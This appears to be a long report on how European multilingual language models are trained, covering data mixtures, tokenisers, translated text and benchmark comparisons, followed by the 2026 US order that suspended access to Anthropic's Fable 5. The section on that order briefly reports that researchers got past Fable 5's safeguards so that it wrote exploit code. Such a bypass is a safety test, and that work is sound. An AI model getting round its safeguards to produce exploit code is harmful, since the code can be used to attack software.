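Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of one language, say Swedish, and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on equal parts of Swedish and another language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same Swedish loss:

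score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model) / (tokens for the single-language model)

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has used exactly 42 billion of Swedish, and the score is 0, meaning the other language neither helped nor hindered. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, because it used only 31.5 billion tokens of Swedish. A negative score means the other language hindered training.

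Most pairs of languages interfered with each other slightly. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Belonging to the same language family also reduced interference, but by less. This puts Greek and Bulgarian at a disadvantage, because they share a script with few of Europe's large languages. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, did help each other, which supports the Swedish decision to supplement GPT-SW3's training data with Nordic text.

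English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. French followed with 16 and Spanish with 13. The benefit often went only one way. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much help it got in return, although closely related languages were more even.

The researchers measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 scores directly. They predicted the rest from how a multilingual model's loss changed when they trained it further on one language. The predictions matched the measured scores fairly well, but a team choosing a partner language should treat any single score with caution. Surprisingly, Hebrew was among the five best partners for 11 languages.

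### Adapting a model or starting afresh

The same study offers the best available estimate of when a team should train its own model instead of adapting an existing one. Longpre and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages and continued its pretraining on a single language. They compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch on that language alone.

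The adapted model performed better at first because of its earlier training. The new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why the early advantage eventually becomes a disadvantage, or why the crossover point varies so much.

Most European languages don't have enough text to reach that point. Even the lower figure is more than all the Czech text in HPLT 3.0 and about twice the Finnish, so a team working in either language would have to repeat text to reach it. The Estonian model EstLLM used a mixture of about 36 billion tokens and the Greek model Krikri used roughly 110 billion, both in the range where adapting is better.

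The crossover also comes later for larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach it grows with the 1.65th power of the number of parameters, so the number of tokens grows with the 0.65th power. An 8-billion-parameter model would reach it after about 350 to 700 billion tokens. Starting from a stronger model, such as Llama 3 with about 15 times as many training tokens, should delay the crossover further.

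Longpre and colleagues based the comparison only on loss in the target language, which leaves out the main reason to adapt a model: keeping its English, mathematics and code. A model trained only on Czech might predict Czech text slightly better than an adapted one and still be far less useful to a Czech ministry.

### What the loss does not measure

Both October 2025 studies rely mainly on loss. Loss is easy to measure in any language and changes smoothly even in small models, but it does not always reflect what people want from a model, as the Basque experiments showed.

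Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, used about 1,000 training runs at Apple to measure the gap. They limited Arabic to 200 million tokens to simulate a language with very little text, and trained models with 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. Some runs repeated the Arabic up to 100 times, while others mixed it with fresh English.

Adding English data did not help the smallest model, but it helped more as the models grew. At 1.43 billion parameters, it lowered the Arabic loss by 12.9%, and the best mixture was only 10% Arabic. Carefully tuning the training settings without English lowered the loss by only 3.1%. A 600-million-parameter model trained on both languages had a lower Arabic loss than the best 1.43-billion-parameter model trained only on Arabic.

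The effect on school science questions in Arabic was larger. The Arabic-only models got 30 to 32% right at every size, compared with 25% for guessing. The largest mixed model scored about 6 points higher than its Arabic-only counterpart. Jeha and colleagues estimate that adding English helped as much as having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic text when measured by loss, but 2 to 13 times as much when measured by the questions. The English pages supply facts that the repeated Arabic pages lack.

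The mixed models were also trained with more compute. At the largest size, the full mixed run used nearly five times as many training tokens as the Arabic-only run. This is a realistic comparison for a team with enough computing time but too little text. It does not show that English is better than the same amount of new Arabic text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that mixing in English brought no benefit when text in the other language was unlimited. The gain should therefore be larger for Maltese, which has little text, than for German.

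If loss understates how much English helps a small language, Foroutan and colleagues may have underestimated how much English a training mixture can usefully contain. Loss may also fail to show when a model's English gets worse. Neither October 2025 study covered post-training, during which a model can lose abilities it had as a base model.

### Instructions in several languages

The trade-off also arises in post-training, on a smaller scale, since each instruction in Italian could have been one in English. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 503,000 instructions with answers in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, just under a third of them in English. They trained nine base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on this collection. For comparison, they also trained the same nine base models on the English collections they had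 built it from.

With the multilingual instructions, seven of the nine models did worse in English and seven did better in the other languages. These are the average differences in points, calculated from the published scores:

| | All tests | Without one test |
|---|---|---|
| English | −2.5 | −0.5, without questions about a passage |
| Other languages | +1.9 | −0.1, without the safety test |

Almost all of the English loss comes from a test of answering questions about a passage. The multilingual instructions lowered scores on this test even more in the other languages, by about 12 points on average, so a shortage of English is unlikely to be the cause. The models may have learned to phrase their answers in a way that scores poorly on the test.

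The gain in other languages comes entirely from a test of whether models avoid harmful answers. Baiamonte and colleagues had replaced many of the original answers as well as translating them, and one of the original collections paired harmful requests with unsafe answers. The better answers probably improved safety more than the extra languages did. On this evidence, multilingual instructions reduced English performance only slightly, but they also improved little in the other languages apart from safety.

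A smaller experiment, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), suggests that a modest number of examples in another language is enough. Replacing 2,000 or 8,000 of the 24,000 English training examples with examples in another language left English performance stable. Using only English carried its own risk, since extra English examples of a retrieval task lowered accuracy on the same task in Tamil from 93.7% to 67.0%, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

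### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

Developers use reinforcement learning to train recent models to work through hard problems in writing before they answer. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts a problem with a checkable answer several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. A national team has to choose the language of the problems and the language the model reasons in.

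*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) tested both choices on nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models made eight attempts at each of a set of logic and mathematics puzzles in 11 languages, including German, French and Spanish. A correct answer earned a reward, plus a bonus if the model had reasoned in the chosen language.

Reasoning in English gave better results, but only by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was small for French and German and larger for Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. An authority whose staff need to read the reasoning in a large European language could reasonably accept that loss. The study trained no models in Estonian, Polish or any other smaller EU language, where the gap might be wider.

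The language of the problems mattered even less for similar puzzles. Training on English problems raised the models' English scores by an average of 25.9 points. Training on German problems alone still raised them by 23.8, so what a model learns about reasoning in one language mostly carries over to others.

Three of the nine models were Qwen3 models that their Chinese developer, Alibaba, had already trained to reason. After further training in a single language, these three lost an average of 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics problems in that language and 14 to 21 points in others, while their scores on easy problems rose slightly. Training on English problems largely prevented these losses, and training on a mixture of all 11 languages helped less. When the training problems were in Swahili or Telugu, the three models also became much worse at some tasks written in English.

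Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same settings for every model, so better settings might avoid some of the damage. They also left out a common safeguard that penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. Until someone tests those remedies, a team that further trains a foreign reasoning model in the team's own language would be wise to keep English problems in the training data. It would also be wise to check hard mathematics separately, since an average over easier tests would not reveal the loss.

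## Models for all of Europe's languages, 2024 to December 2026

A Polish team can give nearly all of its non-English training text to Polish, but a team that wants to serve the EU's 24 official languages has to divide that share among 23 of them. French has plenty of text on the web, while Maltese has very little. The team can allocate training text in proportion to what is available, which neglects Maltese, or make the shares more equal, which leaves much of its French text unused.

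OpenGPT-X, a German research project, released Teuken-7B, one of the first models for all of Europe's languages, in 2024. The model has 7 billion parameters. The developers built a multilingual tokeniser with about 250,000 entries and trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens, around 60% of them in languages other than English. German centres supplied around two million hours of computing time. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks*, improving the model's test scores would require better training text and more computing power.

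### EuroLLM keeps the best text for last

Researchers in Lisbon, Paris, Edinburgh and elsewhere built EuroLLM for the EU's 24 official languages and 11 others, such as Norwegian, Ukrainian and Chinese. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) explains that EU citizens also need a model that can translate and answer questions in languages from outside the EU. The first large version has 9 billion parameters, and a version with 22 billion followed in February 2026. The developers trained each on about 4 trillion tokens and used the same 128,000-entry tokeniser for both.

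*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) puts English at roughly half of EuroLLM's training data. German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese made up 27%, six large languages such as Chinese and Russian 14%, and all the other European languages 9%. That 9% is at most 360 billion tokens for about 22 languages, an average of about 16 billion each. Bergmanis and colleagues built a rival model, but their figures are consistent with the amount of text available in each language.

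EuroLLM's developers also changed the mixture during training. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) they describe three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | Learning rate | Main changes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | Rises, then stays constant | Lowest of three quality tiers of web pages, plus code, mathematics and translated sentences |
| 2 | 400 billion | Falls to a tenth of its peak | Middle tier, plus whole translated documents, artificial textbooks and school mathematics problems |
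| 3 | At least 60 billion | Falls to zero | Top tier, plus artificial mathematics problems, machine-translated textbooks, and long books and code |

Developers like to put their best text at the end of training because, as the learning rate falls, later text disturbs less of what the model has already learned. This matters most for a small language, which has little good text that would otherwise be scattered among trillions of tokens.

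The team sorted the pages with a program that scores how educational each page is from 0 to 5. To train the program, the team translated scored English pages into the other languages. The program therefore gives higher scores to Latvian pages that resemble good English ones, and may undervalue local subjects. The finished model's scores can't show how much the phases helped, because the 9-billion-parameter version also had three phases.

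### EuroLLM, Apertus and models built for English

The Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025, is the largest European model in this group. Its bigger version has 70 billion parameters. Its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the tokens were non-English. They used the tokeniser from a Mistral model because it did best in their comparisons and had a smaller vocabulary (about 131,000 entries) than the alternatives.

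EuroLLM's developers compared the chat versions of these models with several others. Their results predate Apertus 1.5, which came out in July 2026. The translation score estimates quality from 0 to 100 by comparing a translation with the original text and a human translation.

| Model | General knowledge in English | General knowledge in EU languages | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
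| EuroLLM 9B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 57.3 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 81.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.9 | 61.7 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 80.1 | 68.2 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 77.3 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 84.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM 22B beat Apertus 70B on general knowledge with a third of the parameters and about a quarter of the training text. The difference probably comes from post-training rather than the language mixture, because the Apertus base model is still ahead of the EuroLLM one. EuroLLM's developers had just replaced their instruction data with a new collection of 10.6 million examples, about 60% English, 20% other languages, and 20% code, mathematics and science. The new data raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score for general knowledge in EU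 languages from 55.0 to 61.5, even though the old and new versions started from similar base models. This gain is larger than the gap between EuroLLM 22B and Apertus 70B.

OLMo 3.1, a fully open American model trained mainly on English, scored slightly higher than EuroLLM 22B on knowledge in EU languages but translated far worse. Similarly, English text seemed to help the Finnish model Poro solve problems in Finnish without improving its written Finnish. A team can apparently get much of a model's knowledge from English text, but needs text in the other languages to make it write them well. European projects are not alone in producing models that translate well, since Google's Gemma 3 matched EuroLLM 22B in translation and did much better in the other three columns.

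Small differences in translation scores don't mean much. Apertus 70B scored lower than Apertus 8B on this test but higher on another (82.0 to 80.0), so part of its low score here may come from how the chat version handled the task.

### TildeOpen and equal treatment

Tilde, the Latvian company that won computing time in the Large AI Grand Challenge, thought that European projects had limited the role of English but had not helped the smaller languages enough. Its model, TildeOpen, has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 languages. Bergmanis and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens, half as many as were used for EuroLLM.

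They first trained a tokeniser on a sample of text, ran it on translations of the same sentences, and counted the tokens in each language. They then adjusted each language's share of the sample and retrained the tokeniser until the counts were about equal. With the final tokeniser, which has 131,072 entries, a text in Latvian takes about as much computation to process as the same text in German.

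This equality covers only 17 "focus" languages, most of them from central and eastern Europe. Irish, Maltese, Danish and several others each account for 20 million bytes of a sample of more than 4 billion. Bergmanis and colleagues call this baseline support, so a Maltese authority would gain little from the design.

For pretraining, the team repeated scarce text up to about two and a half times. This raised Estonian from 15.4 billion tokens to 26.1 billion and Latvian from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion. English had 397 billion, about 15 times as much as Estonian, whereas on the web the ratio is over 1,000. This left less room for the larger languages. Spanish, for example, got 40.6 billion tokens, less than half as many as Polish. The full mixture was 20% English, 11% code, 3% mathematics, 4% translation pairs and 62% other languages.

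The team then alternated between two ways of dividing the text among the languages. It gave them roughly equal shares for the first 150 billion tokens, shares proportional to the available text for the next 1.35 trillion, and roughly equal shares again for the last 500 billion. The long middle phase uses the plentiful English, French and German text, and the equal phases give the smaller languages more weight at the start and while the learning rate falls. Some languages had too little text to receive an equal share. The equal phases total 650 billion tokens, or about 19 billion for each of 34 languages, and eight of the languages had less than that in the entire run.

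Bergmanis and colleagues compared the result with a preview of EuroLLM 22B, Spain's ALIA 40B and Google's Gemma 2. These are average scores across languages for the base models:

| Test | TildeOpen 30B | EuroLLM 22B | ALIA 40B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Questions about a passage | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| General knowledge, translated from an American test | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
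| School exams in their original languages | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

TildeOpen did best on grammar and reading, but Gemma 2 did better on knowledge and was slightly ahead on the English reading test. Two professional editors per language also marked the mistakes in texts the models wrote in Latvian and Estonian. In Latvian, they found fewer than one mistake per 100 words from TildeOpen, three from EuroLLM and almost ten from Gemma 2. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many mistakes as EuroLLM. The editors checked only two to four thousand words per model and language, but the tenfold difference between TildeOpen and Gemma 2 in Latvian is too large to be explained by the small sample.

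The team attributes the results to how it divided the text among languages, but it did not train a comparison model with ordinary shares. Better filtering or the model's larger size could explain part of the lead. The alternation may have mattered less than the larger shares for small languages, since Foroutan and colleagues found that the order of languages made little difference when training from scratch.

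Tilde also made political choices about its training data. The team removed websites that the EU has banned for spreading Russian state propaganda. It then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and dropped the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian text. This filtering probably makes the model less likely to repeat propaganda, but it must also have removed some ordinary Russian writing on the same subjects, including writing by critics of the government.

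### Prelude and its 80%

OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists "preserving linguistic and cultural diversity" among its aims. Yet languages other than English make up only 20% of the 10 trillion tokens used to train its first model, Prelude 9B, the smallest share of any model in this group. The remaining 80% includes code and mathematics as well as English, according to the announcement and the model card, so the English share must be lower than the 80% given on the project's website. The data covers 35 languages according to the announcement and 36 according to the model card.

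OpenEuroLLM does not explain in its announcement why it chose this mixture, but it had first run experiments to find the best proportion of each language. According to its *First year progress and next steps* (2026), the consortium trained a range of models with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens each. The report does not include which proportions worked best. The consortium also trained two models with 9 billion parameters and published them as datamix-9b-80-20 and datamix-9b-60-40.

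Training the 80-20 model on 4 trillion tokens took about 700,000 GPU-hours, according to the model card for OpenEuroLLM's *datamix-9b-80-20*. Its developers fixed the share of English, code and mathematics, and divided the rest among the other languages with a minimum of 0.05% each, so even Maltese gets at least 2 billion tokens. If the 60-40 model differs only in its shares, the pair, which anyone can download and test, is the closest any European project has come to a controlled experiment at a useful size.

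Three considerations probably favoured 80%, one of which is the limited supply of text. A 20% share gives the other languages an average of just under 60 billion tokens each. Doubling that would have been easy in French or German, but HPLT 3.0 has too little Finnish text and far less in most smaller languages, so the team would have had to repeat text or add more machine translation.

The consortium also had evidence that what models learn from English text helps them in other languages. In August 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported that reference models trained only on a largely English collection did surprisingly well on multilingual tests of problem-solving. Experiments with growing training budgets had shown that adding English text does little harm to performance in other languages if the amount of text in those languages is maintained.

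Finally, OpenEuroLLM wants others to build on Prelude, and companies that adapt a base model for customer service or programming usually need one that is good at English and code. The consortium would have found it harder to attract them with a model that was excellent in Slovenian but poor at mathematics.

These are good reasons to use a lot of English, but weaker reasons to think that 20% is enough for the other languages, because the tests behind them mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. The OLMo results suggest that a model can pass such tests in a language it does not write well.

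Prelude does give the other languages a large vocabulary. OpenEuroLLM trained a tokeniser for European languages with 262,145 entries, usually given as 256,000, which leaves room for more whole Finnish or Hungarian words. But the model stores 4,096 parameters for each entry at the input and another 4,096 at the output. These total 2.1 billion, nearly a quarter of the model, compared with about a ninth of EuroLLM 9B. Prelude has 6.9 billion parameters left for everything else and EuroLLM 9B has 8.1 billion, a bigger difference than their names suggest.

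The team began training with a constant learning rate and lowered it over the last fifth of the run. It then extended the amount of text the model can process at once from about 4,000 tokens to 256,000. Cornelißen notes that the release includes the summary of training data that the AI Act requires, which matters to companies that have to check where a model's training text came from.

OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude's results only in general terms in its announcement. On multilingual tests of reading, knowledge and grammar, Prelude "ranks consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated". In English it is "broadly competitive with other fully open models at similar scale". For the English tests, the team removed questions that also appeared in the training data. It evaluated German, Norwegian and Finnish in more depth and published those scores separately, but did not say in the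 announcement how good they were.

The English claim is the more modest of the two, even though most of the training text was in English. It compares Prelude only with fully open models, which leaves out Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. OpenEuroLLM also warns that the model is strongest in languages with a lot of text and that users should not mistake fluency for accuracy. It plans to release a chat version within weeks and has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters.

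### Translating English to fill the gap

Some of Prelude's text in other languages is machine-translated English web text. It comes from MultiSynt/MT, a collection that researchers from OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and other projects made because the web could not supply enough text in other languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how they translated 155 million good English pages, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages. The collection contains about 4.8 trillion tokens, an average of 133 billion per language. It has 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish as HPLT 3.0, but only about a fifth as much German or Spanish.

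The team used small translation programs that work sentence by sentence for all 36 languages. It also used Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, to translate the pages into 16 of them, with a larger version for five. Native speakers of seven languages had rated Tower+ best, though each language had only one rater and ten documents. The Tower+ translations took about 3.1 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, more than twice the estimate for training Prelude.

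To test the quality of translated text, Idahl and colleagues trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final test score of those trained on native text after only 28 billion tokens, and their own final score was about 15% higher.

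This doesn't show that translation improves text. The English pages had passed a stricter quality filter than the native pages, so the whole gain could come from better sources. Many of the tests were also translated from English, which suits a model trained on such translations. The comparison is still realistic for a small language, because an equally strict filter would leave hardly any native text.

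Norwegian was a better check because it has tests that Norwegians wrote. Throughout training, models trained on native text were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quizzes from the public broadcaster NRK. They also scored higher on average across a wider set of Norwegian tests. But the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two American tests of common sense and science.

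The evidence on writing style is mixed. An AI judge rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text. People more often preferred the native-text model in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translation-trained model in Norwegian Bokmål. They made only 482 judgments, half of them for Swedish, but their preference for native text in five of the six languages is a reason to doubt the AI judge.

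Idahl and colleagues recommend using translations alongside native text. EuroLLM's developers had done something similar on a smaller scale, adding translated textbooks in eight languages in their last phase. The leaders of EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt* project plan to generate more text for 40 languages and filter it with a new quality model.

### What a model learns from translated English

Even correct translations differ from native writing. They tend to use a less varied vocabulary and keep some of the original's sentence structure, which linguists call translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, measured its effect by reversing the usual direction of translation. Kunz trained small models on English that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with a model trained on the same amount of native English. English has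 the best tests, so small differences are easier to detect.

The models had 125 million parameters. These are some of the results with one gigabyte of training text, where lower perplexity means better prediction of native English:

| Training text | Perplexity, news | Perplexity, web pages | Grammar test, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 11.8 | 15.3 | 75.4 |
| Translated from Swedish | 14.2 | 21.0 | 74.4 |
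| Translated from Czech | 13.7 | 22.3 | 73.3 |
| Translated from Estonian | 14.3 | 22.3 | 72.3 |
| Translated from Maltese | 13.4 | 21.3 | 71.8 |

None of the 24 translated collections matched native English in perplexity, either with one gigabyte of text or with a tenth of that. Part of the gap on web pages arose because the native model had trained on pages from the same collection. In grammar, native English scored highest with one gigabyte, but with a tenth of the text, a few translated collections, including the Swedish one, scored slightly higher.

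The general result probably holds for other languages. Translation programs usually work better into English than out of it, so a Maltese translation of an English page should differ more from native Maltese than these texts did from native English. Kunz also found that grammar scores were higher when the source language resembled English in structure. If similarity also helps when translating from English, text translated from English would teach a model better Swedish than Estonian, but nobody has tested that here.

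The size of the gap generalizes much less well. The models were tiny, and larger ones might overcome the effect or show it more strongly. The translated pages also cover different subjects, which must account for some of the higher perplexity. An Estonian page is still about Estonian matters after Gemma translates it into English.

More importantly, Kunz compared equal amounts of text, whereas someone building a Maltese model has very little native text and can add a hundred times as much in translation. A large amount of slightly unnatural Maltese may well be better than repeating the little native text available, as long as the native text stays in the mixture. Someone building a German model has much less to gain from adding translations.

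### The mixtures side by side

The last column is an estimate from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | English, code and mathematics | Other languages | Tokens in other languages | Vocabulary | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | About 40% | About 60% | 2.4 trillion | 250,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
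| EuroLLM 9B | 9 billion | 4 trillion | About 50% | About 50% | 2 trillion | 128,000 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM 22B | 23 billion | 4 trillion | — | — | — | 128,000 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 34% | 62%, plus 4% translation pairs | 1.2 trillion | 131,000 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 60% | About 40% | 6 trillion | 131,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Prelude 9B | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 80% | 20% | 2 trillion | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²³ |

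The shares for Teuken, EuroLLM and Apertus are approximate because code may count on either side of the split. EuroLLM 22B's shares are probably similar to those of the 9-billion-parameter model, because its developers started from that model's mixture and improved the quality of the text.

A project's percentages are a poor guide to how much text a language gets, because training runs differ in length. TildeOpen gives other languages three times Prelude's share but only about 60% as many tokens, because Prelude's run was five times as long. EuroLLM 9B and Prelude both have 2 trillion tokens in other languages, from shares of 50% and 20%. How a project divides those tokens among the languages matters as much. EuroLLM gave most of them to a dozen large languages, whereas Tilde deliberately moved text towards the Baltic and Slavic ones. Token counts are only roughly comparable, since a tokeniser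 that splits Latvian into fewer pieces fits more Latvian into a billion tokens, and some of Prelude's text is translated from English.

The table cannot show which mixture is best. Apertus 70B took more than ten times as much computing as any of the others, and the chat versions also differ in their post-training, which alone moved EuroLLM's scores by several points. EuroLLM 22B and Prelude took about the same amount of computing, but EuroLLM 22B is a larger model and OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on more text. If Prelude turns out to be worse at Estonian, its 20% share will be only one of several possible causes.

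## 2026: the loss of access to American models and the larger European projects

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released its newest language model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Three days later a US government order led Anthropic to switch both off for all customers worldwide. Supporters of European models had long warned that a foreign government might cut off access in this way.

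### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control directive to suspend all access to the model by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, notes that earlier US export controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

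In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

This only partly explains the order. An American could have used the same trick, so a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy. Anthropic also tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but other researchers could repeat the test on the same public models.

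Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it, as Martin reports. But a dispute with one company can't be the whole explanation, because later in June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, also at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

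On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Axios reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the government's concern about foreign users.

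### What Brussels, Berlin and Paris said

The European Commission objected mildly. On 14 June its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily (2026).

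"Rules can change overnight, and sovereignty means we can still act," Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at a technology fair in Paris on 17 June, according to Davies (2026), in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, warned that a country that didn't help shape the technology could quickly become one of its victims. But Germany had never had access to Mythos, as DPA's *Minister* (2026) points out. The order instead ended the government's talks with Anthropic.

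The French government responded by adding €650 million to the national investment plan for research, infrastructure and companies, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament (the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*). That is nearly ten times the total grants to the main European language models since 2023, although only part of it will go to models. Lescure also expected the order to backfire because it deprived American companies of the models too. He thought Washington would have to adjust it within days (the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*), but the adjustment took a little over two weeks.

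While ministers talked about independence, their governments also tried to regain access to the American models. President Macron used the G7 summit on 17 June to explore access through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports. The Commission held talks with the White House. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

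The EU's main policy response predates the order. On 3 June the Commission proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) puts the investment target at €422 billion over a decade and adds that the Commission had not decided where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

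### What 18 days without Fable show

The order showed that a US government is able and willing to cut off its allies from a model within hours. An ordinary supply contract would not have helped, because Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers but had to comply.

The loss of access is much weaker evidence of how far Europe already depends on such models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting it (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*), but no hospital can have come to rely on a model in that time. Most customers could return to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. But Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warns that a long ban on all American models could seriously damage the economy once businesses have built their processes around AI.

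The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) considers a large or lasting cut-off of traditional services, such as office software and cloud hosting, unlikely but still a concrete risk. It cites Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order by the first Trump administration. Newer AI models are probably more exposed than office software because governments see them as weapons as well as products.

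The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok, a professor in Munich, called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build models that compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He would instead secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

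Röttger is probably right about the next few years, but his alternative depends on European governments being willing to carry out such threats. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reports that EU leaders at the G7 summit had no intention of confronting President Trump over the order.

Neither side puts much emphasis on hosting an open-weight model, which would have kept working on 12 June whichever country it came from. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, but not what Mythos 5 did. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and wants Europe to have several suppliers of its own.

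### Could European models have taken over?

No European model could have replaced Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities, or Fable 5 at the hardest tasks. The strongest European developer was Mistral, a private French company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote the same week, "Today, we do not yet own the best language models." The publicly funded models were further behind. Training the largest of them, Switzerland's Apertus 70B, took about a sixth of the computing that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier.

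The order cut off access to abilities that European models lacked. Opus 4.8 was still available for routine work, such as summarising a file or drafting a letter in Polish, for which several European models might also have been good enough.

Several politicians used the order to call for national models. Geert Wilders wanted the Netherlands to speed up work on its own models, and Jordan Bardella said that nations without their own would increasingly depend on other powers. But matching Mythos 5 would take far more computing power and money than any national project has had. The order is a good argument for a joint European effort and for keeping copies of open models, but it adds little to the case for a separate Dutch or Portuguese model.

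Portugal had a reason to build its Amália model before the order, and would still have it if Washington promised never to restrict a model again. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a model trained on Portuguese web pages in proportion to what is available will tend to write Brazilian Portuguese. Amália came out at the beginning of July, as Fable 5 was returning, and *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) describes it as the country's first open model for European Portuguese.

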